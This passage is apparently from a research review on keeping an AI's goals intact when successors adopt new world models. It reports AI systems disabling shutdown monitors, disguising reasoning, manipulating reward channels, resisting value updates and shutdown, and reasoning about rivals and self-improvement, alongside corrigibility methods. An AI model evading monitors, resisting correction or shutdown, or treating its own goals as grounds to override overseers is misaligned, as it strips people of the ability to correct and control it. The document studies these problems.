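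Demski points out that the score also leaves out how much computation is needed. A clerk can score well even if working out an answer takes a century, as long as the pile of notebooks is small. This is a serious gap for a theory of successors, because the search for more efficient computation is Arbital's reason for expecting ontologies to change early.

### What a predecessor and its successor must share

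In a hand-over, the coin argument applies with the predecessor in Bob's place and the successor in Alice's. Suppose X₁ is a set of measurements on one half of a crystal and X₂ is the same measurements on the other half. The predecessor's latent is whether the crystal is diamond, which it can tell from either half. The successor models the crystal as nuclei and electrons, or as a single record of its lattice. If the successor's latents explain why the two halves resemble each other, they determine whether the crystal is diamond. The new model therefore contained the information that the copied utility function missed when it searched for atoms and returned zero.

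The information can still be hard to read. For example, the product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them with an ordinary computer. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and they expect the agents to have to work hard to find out which latent is which.

Redundancy suggests that the predecessor could reuse its existing test for diamond, which needs measurements of only one half of a crystal. It could take a state of the successor's model, have the successor predict those measurements, and apply the test to the prediction. In the exact case this always gives the right answer, and the predecessor does not have to understand the successor's latents.

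The conditions for this are demanding. The two agents must divide the measurements into the same two parts and assign them the same probabilities. The successor's latents must account for everything that links the two parts. The valued quantity must also show up in both parts, so it is not enough for the predecessor to have a concept it cares about.

Condensation requires the agents to share a list of questions and a set of probabilities for the answers. Demski counts anything an agent wants to know as a question, and the questions can include concepts the agent already believes in. A predecessor could therefore put "How much diamond is there?" on the list. But a successor can organise its knowledge around that question only if it knows what "diamond" refers to in its own model, which is the original problem of ontology identification.

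Even when all the conditions hold, they determine the match only for cases with a non-negligible shared probability. The predecessor and its successor may agree about every stone that either expects to meet, but a diamond made mostly of carbon-14 is almost certainly not among them. Two rules for reading the successor's latents could both satisfy the theorem yet disagree about whether such a stone counts as diamond. The shortcut would still give an answer, but the answer would depend on whether the old test happened to measure hardness or density. The theorem therefore does not settle the earlier choice between plan A and plan B.

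### When the two agents predict differently

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions fits poorly with one purpose of building a successor, which is to predict better. Wentworth and Lorell's bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but not for disagreement about the observations, and even a small disagreement can matter a lot.

Suppose the predecessor cares about a quantity that takes 10,000 bits to describe, such as the full pattern of defects in a crystal. One record always contains this quantity, and a second contains it unless an accident has wiped that record. The predecessor puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, so it expects the second record to leave an average of 0.01 bits unknown. The successor puts the chance at one in a thousand. Their forecasts are very close, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than 0.01 bits. But if the successor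 uses the second record as its latent, which mediates perfectly, then by the successor's probabilities it leaves an average of 10 bits unknown, a thousand times what the predecessor would have expected. The harm is limited because the pattern is missing in only one case in a thousand, but the predecessor could not have calculated that from its own model.

One reply is that the agents only need to agree about X₁ and X₂, which can be a small selection of what they observe. A better theory also has to reproduce the old one's successful predictions, as Einstein's does with Newton's. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check which of their current concepts are likely to survive in future theories.

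The predecessor could therefore choose observations that it already predicts about as well as anyone could. This works well for stones on a table, where a successor has little room to improve. It helps least where the successor has improved most, and a predecessor may have trouble telling in advance which areas those are. Another version of the theory measures information by the length of computer programs instead of by probabilities, and it tolerates approximate agreement.

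If the agents start with the same probabilities and the successor then learns more about X₁ and X₂, an exact match between their latents survives, because ordinary learning never makes an impossible combination possible. A new theory may allow outcomes that the old one ruled out, so the match may not survive a change of theory.

### Values that observations do not settle

People also care about differences that their evidence doesn't reveal, such as whether a vault holds a diamond or a perfect fake. If no observation reveals the difference, it isn't information repeated across observations, and a successor could drop it from its model without predicting any worse.

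Statisticians know a version of this problem from factor models, which psychologists use to explain a set of test scores by a few hidden factors, such as general ability, plus a separate error for each test. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) explains that the scores do not uniquely determine the factors and errors, because together these outnumber the scores. Suppose that a single factor accounts for half the variation in each test, that the factor and errors are normally distributed, and that the scores can predict a share R² of the factor's variation. Another researcher could keep the predictable part of the factor, reverse the sign of the rest, and obtain a second factor that fits the data equally well. The two factors would have a correlation of 2R² − 1. With two tests, R² is 2/3 and the correlation is only 1/3, but with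 twenty tests these rise to about 0.95 and 0.90.

More evidence therefore shrinks the problem, which suggests a reply. The observations in the theorem can include tests that nobody has carried out but somebody could, as long as both agents have probabilities for the results. A fake that looks like diamond on camera might be detected if a laboratory cut it open. If two laboratories could each identify the stone from a separate piece, the difference between diamond and fake would become redundant.

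But the two agents then have to agree on the results of tests that neither has run. A more capable successor may well expect different results, so a test that makes the valued quantity easier to recover may also make agreement harder. Some disputes would remain even with every test available. For example, people who disagree about whether an insect feels pain often also disagree about what would count as evidence.

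### Whether physics supplies one set of concepts

Some people hold the broader view that the physical world itself determines which concepts any capable mind will find. The theorems do not establish this, and several arguments from the philosophy of physics count against it.

Thermodynamics is the favourite example of those who expect convergence, but even there physicists have choices to make. To define the entropy of a classical gas, they divide the possible arrangements and motions of its molecules into cells, and count the cells that fit their large-scale measurements. The molecules' behaviour does not determine how to draw the cells, and different divisions give different values. A defender can answer that once someone has picked two chunks of gas, both give the same temperature. This seems right, but it moves the choice to the selection of the parts. For example, whether a key fits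 a lock is redundant across two attempts to turn the key, because either attempt reveals it, but not across the key and the lock, because neither object reveals it alone. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents have already settled on a division into parts, and do not show that the world forces one on them.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in 1962 that a scientific term takes its meaning from the whole theory around it, so that "mass" in Einstein's theory is a different concept from "mass" in Newton's. Everyday weighings give the same result for both, but heating an object slightly increases its mass according to Einstein and not according to Newton. If an agent whose goal was to gather as much mass as possible learned relativity, it would have to decide whether heating what it already had counted as progress.

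Temperature, like pain in Pärnpuu's ranking, can also have different physical bases. A box of light has a temperature, although light has no molecules. This counts against identifying temperature with molecular motion. It is a weaker objection to natural latents, which are defined only by relations between observations.

Physics may also be less unified than the broader view requires. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the theories do not always fit together smoothly. For example, the theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness along the curved line of light at the bottom of a cup, while the wave theory predicts fringes of finite brightness. The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that explaining such patterns takes ideas from both theories. If much of physics is like this, a system that learned from every scale at once might end up with a patchwork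 of concepts instead of a single scheme. A goal about gemstones could survive that, because it needs only the concepts that deal with gemstones, but a goal meant to apply at every scale would be harder to preserve.

The theorists differ on how objective concepts are. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that Eisenstat's mathematics does not yet reflect this aim, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from differences in how an agent writes them down.

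Another, more ordinary explanation for the similarity between present AI systems is that they learn from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, and that their images and sound come from cameras and microphones built to suit human senses. A system trained only on protein folding or simulations of quantum particles might not form concepts such as "dog" and "chair".

This explanation weakens the claim that all capable minds converge, but a predecessor needs only its own successor to share its concepts. The successor will probably begin with the same data and sensors, and the predecessor may even train it. The two would gradually have less in common if the successor built its own instruments and ran its own experiments.

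## The view that goals should be passed on by a procedure

Even with a theory of shared concepts, a predecessor would have to settle doubtful cases, such as whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond, for a world model it may not understand. It could leave these cases open by giving its successor an indirect specification, which is a procedure for finding out what to value rather than a description of it. A simple example is "Find out what your programmers want, and do that." The successor would then work out what the procedure refers to in its own world model.

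The commenter who blamed the diamond example for the difficulty had argued for this approach in an earlier comment under the Arbital article. According to the commenter, nobody who favours an indirect specification plans to pick out the programmers by hand in the system's ontology. The system, starting in a world it does not know, has to learn from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to. If its model of physics changes, it can relearn the word in the same way. It probably will not need to, because its beliefs about who the programmers are will change along with its other beliefs and help it revise them.

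For example, an agent might know its programmer as the person who types at a certain keyboard, and learn about atomic nuclei from what that person types. Its confidence in the new physics would then depend partly on its knowledge of the programmer, so it would be odd if accepting the physics left it unable to identify the programmer.

This is convincing for an agent that learns gradually, but a newly built successor has no earlier beliefs to adjust. The predecessor could pass on the records it learned the word from, and let the successor learn the word from them. But two learners can agree about every recorded case and still disagree about new ones, as the direct translator and the human simulator did in the SmartVault example.

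A procedure mainly addresses the problem of how to give a system a small amount of information that directs it to human values, so that it will learn them. *The Pointers Problem*, an online discussion post, calls this the compressed pointer problem and lists ontology mismatch separately, because even a precise record of someone's values would be in different terms from the system's own.

### Goals about sense data

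The commenter says that indirect specifications define behaviour "directly in terms of perceptions". This may sound like the kind of goal that de Blanc rejected as only a proxy for what designers want. AIXI, for example, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive in its reward channel, and may try to manipulate the outside system that supplies them.

Hibbard reports an argument by Ring and Orseau that makes the danger more precise. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent choose its own observations. Suppose the agent assigns probability *P* to such a box existing, the highest possible reward is 1, and the agent expects an average reward of *r* from behaving honestly. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*, and ignoring it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). The agent should therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If honest behaviour earns 0.8, the threshold is about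 0.83. The agent can raise *P* by exploring until it finds the box, and a more capable successor would probably find it sooner.

An indirect specification can instead use perceptions as evidence. An agent whose goal is for its webcam to show a contented programmer can achieve it by putting a photograph in front of the lens. For an agent that uses the webcam to find out what the programmer wants, the photograph would only block a source of information. De Blanc's objection applies only to the first agent.

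### Matching a description to each new model

Hibbard worked out an example of an agent that uses its perceptions as evidence. The agent learns a model of its environment, then computes its utility from the model's state. As in the John Smith example, a program matches the designers' description of the goal to the model.

The example world has three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At every step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new value of *s* is true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true, and false otherwise, but this result is flipped with probability 0.01. The agent sees *s* and *v* but not *r*, and it can overwrite both readings with any values. It scores 1 whenever its output matches "the environment variable that is not observed", a phrase its designers wrote before it had a model. Two variables cannot produce the sequence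 of readings, so during training the agent will very probably learn a model with three, and the matching program will match the phrase to *r*.

This agent has no reason to falsify its readings. Each value of *r* is the previous value of *s*, so an agent that watches *s* always knows what *r* will be next. If it overwrites the readings, it has to guess, and its guesses get worse as the occasional reversals accumulate. Hibbard explains more generally that an agent whose utility depends on hidden parts of its model does better when it can estimate those parts accurately. He notes an exception for worlds without randomness, because once an agent has learned such a world, it no longer needs to observe it.

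The approach also addresses a problem in the theorems on self-modification, where an agent judges every change by its current beliefs and so expects no gain from a better world model. Hibbard's agent does not have to approve a better model in advance. It fits its model to the record of what has already happened, leaving the description unchanged, and considers the future only when it chooses actions or thinks about changing its goal.

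Hibbard accepts that the match between the two may then change. He suggests that people also learn a model of the world and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers. An agent that finds no match may keep learning in case one appears.

But a model that predicts better could break the match. Suppose a successor discovers that a hidden fourth variable causes the reversals of *s*, which had seemed random. "The environment variable that is not observed" now fits two variables. The description "a delayed copy of *s*" would have fit only *r*, but to choose it, the designers would have had to guess which features would still single out *r* in a model that nobody had learned yet.

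Designers might avoid the guesswork by referring to whatever explains a set of examples. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes imaginary scientists who care about gliders, which are moving patterns in a simulated world of cells. A short enough explanation of their observations would let them see that a glider is a certain pattern of five cells. People may be unable to read an explanation of a system with trillions of parameters this way, so the organisation wants an automatic method that uses the explanation to detect gliders in new cases. The ultimate purpose is to distinguish observations caused by safe people from those caused by tampering.

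Arbital suggests looking for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but warns that a very advanced agent might reason about distant superintelligences. If these could be relied on to run many simulations of agents in exactly its position, the most probable cause of its sense data would be a simulation, and the superintelligences could make that cause anything they liked. This would matter only to an agent that took such possibilities seriously, which a highly capable successor is more likely to do than its predecessor.

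### Asking people and learning from them

A successor could instead learn its values from people it can still consult. In the carbon-14 example, asking the programmers was better than guessing. An agent can also learn from what people do. Hibbard describes a proposal by Dewey (2011), in which an agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions and adjusts the probability of each as evidence comes in. But if the predecessor wrote all of these functions in its own ontology, the successor would have to translate the whole pool.

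People's behaviour also reflects their beliefs about the world. A prospector may hoard quartz, believing it is diamond. A system that knows the difference, and assumes that the prospector knows it too, will conclude that the prospector values quartz. To infer the prospector's values correctly, the system has to model the prospector's beliefs in the prospector's terms, and then identify what those beliefs refer to in its own terms. Learning values from people therefore replaces a mismatch between the predecessor's and successor's models of the world with one between people's models and the successor's.

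Passing on a procedure for consulting people has an advantage in a long chain of successors. When each generation copies a translated goal from the one before, its mistakes add to the earlier ones. A successor that consults people directly can correct its predecessor's misunderstandings, as long as the chain has preserved the practice of consulting the right people and accepting what they say.

An agent that is unsure what people want may accept correction for that reason alone. In the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an AI system tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. When the person asks the system to shut down, the request is evidence that shutting down is best. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that this result depends on the system already aiming at the person's utility, which is the difficult part.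 The result can also fail if the parties have only partial information.

### How Hudson's transformation works

Hudson's own method applies to almost any goal, including a mistaken one. He calls a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid goal changes that people send through designated channels. Shutdown counts as one such change.

He uses the example of an agent that must cross a tile to reach a target. The tile sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button off the direct path disables these requests. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is worth 10, that the tile sends a request half the time, and that the detour to the button reduces the target's value to 8. If designers only forbid the agent to refuse requests, the direct path is worth 5 on average, so the agent will go to the button first. If they give it a large reward for being shut down, it will wait on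 the tile until a request arrives.

Hudson gives the agent the ability to refuse requests at no cost, and then rewards it as though it had refused even when it accepts. Let *a* be an ordinary action, such as a step towards the target, and let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the same action combined with refusing or accepting any update. In state *s*, the new reward for *a*ᵢ is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q_G(s, a₀) if i = 0.

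Here Q_G(s, a₀) is the expected total discounted reward under the original goal *G* if the agent took the action, refused updates and kept pursuing *G*. The bonus δ is a small positive number. With δ = 1, the example has these values.

| Route and response | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refusing requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct, accepting requests | 5 | 11 |
| Button first, refusing requests | 8 | 8 |
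| Button first, accepting requests | 8 | 9 |

The agent's best choice is now to go straight to the target and accept shutdown if asked. It gains nothing by pressing the button, because the calculation already assumes it can refuse. It also gains nothing by provoking a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept shutdown, whether or not anyone asks.

The transformed agent is myopic, meaning it cares only about the reward for its present step, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later use. The prediction built into that reward still lets it act with as much foresight as the original agent. It also receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so rewriting its own goal would come too late to raise that reward. The agent would still lose no reward for an action that happened to block requests with no downside to itself, so Hudson advises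 making sure that disrupting the channel has at least a slight downside.

Hudson tested this in a small simulated world with a designated shutdown tile and an undesignated one. Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted designated shutdown about 90% of the time, roughly as often as the tile sent a request. None of the four alternative training methods reached 10%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown pressed the button that disabled the designated tile in 63% of runs in one version of the world and 80% in another.

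He also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. A prompt based on the transformation reduced this to 1%, but it explicitly told the models not to disable the monitor, so the drop may show little more than obedience. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17% to 0.1%, which is better evidence because the prompt did not forbid disguise. None of the experiments involved an agent that built another agent.

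### Recursive corrigibility and Theorem 3.6

A corrigible agent has no reason of its own to build corrigible successors, because it chooses the same actions as an agent with the original goal, and that goal is better served by a successor that nobody can redirect. Hudson therefore defines a stronger property, recursive corrigibility. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and every agent that it gives its holder a reason to create also has a recursively corrigible goal.

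To obtain this property, he first extends the power of refusal to cover updates sent to any agent that the original one creates. If the original agent values a corrigible successor assuming that updates to it can be refused, that successor is at least as attractive as a stubborn one. He then subtracts a penalty δ_P from the value of any action that would create an agent without the property. The penalty exceeds the difference between the highest and lowest possible action values. For example, if values run from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 reduces the value of creating even the most useful forbidden successor to −1, which is lower than the value of doing nothing useful.

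A basic goal is one that places no value on what the agent's own goal is. By Theorem 3.6, the recursive transformation turns every basic goal into a recursively corrigible one. In the proof, corrigibility follows from Hudson's earlier theorem, and the penalty ensures that creating a forbidden agent is never the best action.

The second part of the theorem is that the transformation does not reduce performance before the first request for an update. This needs a further assumption, Condition 1, roughly that two agents who take the same action bring about the same results even if their goals differ. This condition would fail if people cooperated more readily with corrigible agents, though Hudson expects that to help the corrigible agent. The theorem compares performance with that under the penalised goal, not the original one. An agent that could do its job only by building an incorrigible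 successor would therefore perform worse than it would with the original goal, and this would not contradict the theorem.

Hudson assumes the designers already know which actions create agents without the property. He says a full definition of these actions is beyond the paper's scope and suggests approximating them as those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Deciding whether a successor with an unfamiliar world model has an incorrigible goal may be as hard as deciding whether it still wants diamonds.

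The proof assumes that all generations share one set of states. Each state consists of the agent's current goal and a description of everything else, and every possible goal is a reward function over those same states. A successor that modelled the world in new terms would need a goal over states outside this set. Hudson extends his main result to agents that observe only part of the world, but their beliefs still concern the same states.

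If we read the states as the world itself and not as anybody's model of it, every agent's goal applies directly to the world, so the proof assumes the link that ontology identification is supposed to supply. The proof also assumes this link for the correction signal, which Hudson represents by a function that marks the states in which someone has sent an update through a designated channel. A successor with a different ontology would need a new version of this function, and the theorem does not provide one.

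### Finding the programmers again

An agent that wants to ask its programmers about carbon-14 must first find them in its new model. Arbital considers two ways to define them. If the designers define the programmers by particular sense data, such as the input from one webcam, the agent has the same weaknesses as one with goals about percepts. A broader definition lets the agent replace its webcam, but the agent then has to find the programmers in each new model. Arbital concludes that designers should record the dependency either way.

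One of its suggestions is to identify the programmers as the agents that caused the AI system's code. This would probably work for the first system in a chain, but the second system's code comes from the first. If the second system applied the description to itself, it could conclude that the first was its programmer and direct its questions to that system. To prevent this, the first system would have to change the description to something like "the people who caused the first code in this line", which would require knowing which part of the description mattered.

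The word "programmer" can also become ambiguous. A successor might predict its programmers so well that consulting the prediction was quicker than waiting for their answer. Its predecessor could not do this, so nothing in the predecessor's experience would show whether an accurate simulation of the programmers counted as the programmers. This is the carbon-14 problem again, but here a successor that wrongly treated the simulation as the programmers would cut the real ones out of the process meant to correct its mistakes.

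A successor that has found the right people still has to understand their instructions. "Stop" requires little translation. "Carbon-14 counts as carbon" requires the successor to connect two words with its own model, and a completely new goal has to be stated in terms it can apply. A procedure is therefore most secure for shutdown and least secure for detailed amendments. Hudson's updates avoid the translation problem because every replacement goal is already a function of the shared states.

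### Why one referent may be easier than many

Defenders of procedures can reply that identifying one source of correction is much easier than identifying everything of value. A goal that covers human welfare depends on many concepts, and a successor might misidentify any of them. If it still listens to the right people, they can point out its mistakes, explain what they mean in several ways, and notice when it has misunderstood.

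The single referent may also be unusually easy to find, since people leave the kind of repeated evidence that natural latents require. A message can carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Checking the signature takes arithmetic on a string of bits, which is the same whether the world consists of atoms or quantum fields. The check cannot show who holds the key, so an agent with a reason to forge messages might steal it. But an agent with Hudson's transformed goal earns the same reward whether or not a message arrives, so it lacks the usual reason to forge one.

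Whether this is enough depends on how reliable the alternatives are. Suppose that a direct translation of the goal is right with probability *d*, and that people who are consulted will notice and repair a wrong one with probability *c*. Suppose also that the successor identifies the right people with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and that listening to the wrong ones always ruins the outcome. The procedure then succeeds with probability *p*[*d* + (1 − *d*)*c*], which is better than translation alone if

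p > d / [d + (1 − d)c].

If people repair half of all mistakes and the translation is right half the time, the procedure is better when *p* is above about 0.67. If the translation is right 90% of the time, *p* has to be above about 0.95. Correction is therefore most useful when translation is poor. Relying on correction also concentrates the risk, because a successor that listens to the wrong people will resist the right ones when they try to correct it. Hudson warns that whoever controls the channel could use it to redirect a beneficial goal to serve private interests.

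Defenders of this view would have to show that some procedure still refers to the same thing when the model changes. Arbital outlines a suitable series of tests. In the first, an agent learns a simple causal network and has a goal about the cause of a cause of its sense data. A program then has to find the object of that goal in whatever network the agent has learned. Later tests would add information that changes the network, and then use environments in which more than one match is reasonable. A test for successors would also have to let the agent build a second agent that has a different kind of model but still takes corrections from the same people.

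Critics would need a better example than programmers made of carbon atoms, since the commenter argues that nobody proposes to define programmers by what they are made of. They would have to describe a system that learned the word "programmer" from experience and can still hold a conversation with its programmers, but starts to take its corrections from something else when its world model changes. The successor that consults its own simulation of the programmers is a plausible candidate. Critics would also have to show that ordinary training could produce such a system, and that the programmers would not notice in time to stop it.

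## The view that goals will change or self-improvement will stop

People who propose translation maps, shared concepts or procedures hope to keep a goal intact when the world model changes. Other writers doubt that this can or should happen. Some expect a capable agent's goals to change as it learns, while others expect the agent to see the danger to its goals and refuse to build a successor.

### Goals that turn out to be about nothing

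Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, argues that almost any capable AI has an incentive to keep its goals and a conflicting incentive to improve its world model, which may reveal that those goals made no sense. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to a goal such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life.

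This case is harder than the diamond maximiser's because the new model has nothing that corresponds to souls, whereas it has nuclei with six protons that correspond to carbon atoms. Even so, it is not clear that the AI would acquire a new goal. If it were certain that souls do not exist, it would have no reason to do anything in particular. If it had even a slight doubt, it would keep promoting church attendance, just as the diamond maximiser's successor kept working for the old kind of diamond. It would need some further motive to start caring about kindness or conscious experience instead.

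Tegmark looks for that motive in human psychology. People often change their goals as they grow up and learn more, and he sees no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. He also expects an AI that understands how it works to examine its goals from the outside and perhaps find them banal. Like Soares, he compares this to people's use of contraception. A brain that calculated its number of descendants before every action would have needed too many resources, so people evolved rough preferences instead, such as a taste for sweet food, which they now satisfy with diet drinks.

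Someone who buys a diet drink is still acting on a taste for sweetness. People kept that preference after learning what it was for, so the example does not show an agent giving up a goal it already has. Growing up is better evidence of that, although children do not choose how their brains develop. Tegmark himself finds it plausible that an adult would refuse an intelligence-boosting implant that created a wish to kill loved ones.

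He also claims that the only goals sure to stay well defined are those stated in physical quantities, such as entropy, computing capacity or the fraction of matter that takes the form of some organism. He knows of no such goal that people would want a powerful system to maximise, and he suspects that human beings are not the best means of achieving any of them. His claim seems too strong, because De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent had a physical goal, stated in terms of moving atoms, that lost its meaning when the physics changed. Goals about everyday things such as chairs and friends might well survive a change in physics better than goals about particles.

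### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Omohundro's argument implies that an agent that lets its goal change is making a mistake. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They accept that an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal that it keeps, but argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a means that the goal requires. Before the change it has not yet failed at anything, and afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it has no obligation to pursue it. Similarly, a student who stops wanting to be a doctor is not irrational for skipping anatomy lectures.

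The natural reply is that the agent decides while it still has the old goal. Suppose a diamond maximiser can press a button at noon that will make it want graphite from 12:01. Pressing it would result in far fewer diamonds, and at noon the agent cares about diamonds at all later times. If rationality requires the agent to choose the best means available at noon, it has to leave the button alone. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents are designed to leave it alone. Hudson's myopic agents, which care only about the present step, do not have this reason to leave it alone. The dispute is therefore partly about what having a goal involves, and a theory that fits a maximiser may not fit a person or a neural network.

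The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory and finds that, even if an agent's desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases its choices towards preserving those desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more options open. A bias towards preserving desires is weaker than a requirement to preserve them, but it supports the claim that rational agents will tend to keep their goals because doing so helps to achieve them. Southan and colleagues also reject that claim.

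The argument has less force when the successor is a separate machine, because the timing problem mainly concerns agents that rewrite themselves. A predecessor that survives the hand-over still has diamond as its goal, and it fails at that goal if it knowingly builds a successor that turns diamond into graphite.

### Goals that should follow changing people

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) suggests that an AI system's values could also change because the people it serves will change. He thinks that no set of rules can describe human values adequately, so an AI should learn them statistically. He considers systems that adapt to the values of an evolving humanity, but he wants the intention behind the design to stay constant.

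A system that scores outcomes by human approval could raise its score by making people easier to please. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If the system judges the next century by the values people have today, it gains nothing by making their descendants easier to please.

This protection can also stop values from changing. Suppose that people today give a score of 10 to a future in which a forest becomes farmland and 6 to one in which it stays. Fifty years later, after living with the consequences of other clearances, they would give the farmland 4 and the forest 9. A system that uses today's values prefers farmland. If its designers plan to update those values in time to save the forest, the result will score 4 points lower by the system's current values, so it has a reason to prevent the update.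 Everitt and colleagues found the same resistance to updates in agents that learn by replacing their utility function.

Hibbard proposes an agent that models itself and argues that it can keep its utility function consistent with its designers' definition. That definition would have to distinguish value changes that people would endorse from changes that someone imposed on them. Neither people's current values nor their later ones provide an impartial standard for this, because judging by either set favours that set.

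### Two proposals about successors that outgrow their predecessors

In the unreviewed preprint *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues propose that an open-ended intelligence should build successors with a larger vocabulary than its own. They contrast this with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine can change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old one. Hegelich and colleagues think this limits it to what its original axioms can prove.

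They replace the proof with two conditions. The successor must be able to represent its predecessor's validated reasoning through a translation that preserves the structure of that reasoning. It must also settle at least one question that the predecessor's rules could neither prove nor refute.

A successor that knows about nuclei could meet both conditions by reproducing every sound inference about carbon atoms and explaining why a few of those atoms decay. But it could do this whether or not it took "carbon" in the old goal to include carbon-14. Hegelich and colleagues accept that several successors may meet the conditions and that nothing inside the predecessor decides between them. Their conditions also protect reasoning but not goals. They want the system to construct new purposes when the old ones run out, so a change of goal can be a sign that their design is working. The required translation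 is also itself a link between two ontologies, which somebody would have to find.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, another unreviewed preprint, asks whether a system that rewrites the tests by which it recognises itself remains the same system. He represents an update as an operation *U*, the tests as *D* and the system's description of itself as *R*. The expression [*U*, *D*] = *UD* − *DU* is zero when the order of updating and testing makes no difference. If the self-description consists of combinations of *D* with operations that the update leaves alone, then

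[*U*, *R*] = Σ_j A_j [*U*, *D*] B_j

for some operations A_j and B_j. A mismatch between updating and testing therefore carries over into the self-description, unless the terms happen to cancel.

Suppose a system can be in state A or state B. Its test accepts A and rejects B, and an update swaps the two. Starting in state A, the system passes if it tests itself before updating and fails if it updates first. Perrier concludes that the identity of such a system depends on which part an observer decides to hold fixed. He notes that current designs hold something fixed. The Gödel machine, for instance, keeps fixed the background against which it proves that a change is beneficial.

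The algebra allows an exception. If the system also has a state C that neither the update nor the test changes, C persists however often A and B trade places. Perrier's corollary narrows the search for such a state but does not rule one out. Keeping the goal in C might not preserve it, however, because an unchanged utility function was not enough to preserve the diamond maximiser's goal. The predecessor also doesn't need to establish that its successor is the same system, only that the successor has the goal of maximising diamond.

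### The argument for refusing to build a successor

If an agent has no reliable way to carry its goal over, it could decline to improve itself. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues that an AI about as intelligent as a person should worry that a smarter version of itself will not share its goals, just as people worry that a smarter AI will not share theirs.

Salib (2024) develops this into a full argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He credits the economist Joshua Gans with an earlier formal model, but notes that it assumes an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that the AI cannot align those systems. Salib makes neither assumption.

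His main example is an AI that people train to make paper clips. During training, it receives rewards for bending metal into shape and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then considers training a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, and the people who designed the reward might call it an improvement, but it would be a disaster to its predecessor because it would divert metal from bending to casting.

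Copying the reward function, or even sharing a single running instance of it, does not solve the problem, because the reward function itself need not be either system's goal. Salib supports this with an experiment on an AI that was rewarded for opening chests. Each chest required a key, and in training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

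Salib's AI faces a harder problem than most of the formal work assumes. The diamond maximiser could read its own utility function, but the goal of Salib's AI is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. It has to find the goal in its own model before it can look for a counterpart in its successor's.

Salib expects an AI to be able first to recognise the risk of a misaligned successor, then to improve itself, and last to align what it builds, because each is harder than the one before. Most people can follow the argument for the risk, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. Improving an AI also seems easier than improving it while controlling its goals, because there are more ways to do the former. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", and that people will have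 a chance to solve alignment during the pause.

### What the agent stands to gain

Salib does not compare the possible gain with the risk, though the conclusion depends heavily on this comparison. Suppose an agent can achieve *v* alone and *G* with a successor that shares its goal, and that a successor with any other goal leaves it with nothing. If the probability that the successor shares the goal is *p*, building it has an expected value of *pG*. The agent should build when *p* is greater than *v*/*G*.

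| Achievable alone (*v*) | Achievable with a faithful successor (*G*) | Build if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10,000,000 | 0.000001 |

An agent that only has to keep one room clean is close to the top row. It might still want to check its work endlessly, but extra capability can raise its score only slightly, so it has little reason to risk building a successor. A diamond maximiser is nearer the bottom row, because a successor might fill a galaxy with diamond. It should build one even if the successor will almost certainly want something else. Salib's argument is therefore weakest for the agents with unlimited goals that people worry about most.

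The argument is stronger if the agent can wait. Suppose *G* is 100 and a successor built today has an even chance of sharing the goal. Further research would raise that chance to 0.95, but the delay would reduce *G* to 99. Building now has an expected value of 50, and waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 99, or about 94. An ambitious agent should then wait too, but only until more research is no longer worth the delay. This fits Salib's prediction of a plateau better than a permanent refusal to build a successor.

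The calculation also assumes that the agent can estimate *p*. When the successor's world model is unfamiliar, the agent may have no good basis for an estimate, and in the case shown in the bottom row, it would build the successor for almost any value of *p* it guessed.

### Rivals

Waiting is attractive only if a rival is unlikely to build first. In the same example, suppose a rival creates a powerful system during the delay with probability *r*, leaving the agent with nothing. Waiting is then worth about 94(1 − *r*), which falls below 50 once *r* exceeds about 0.47.

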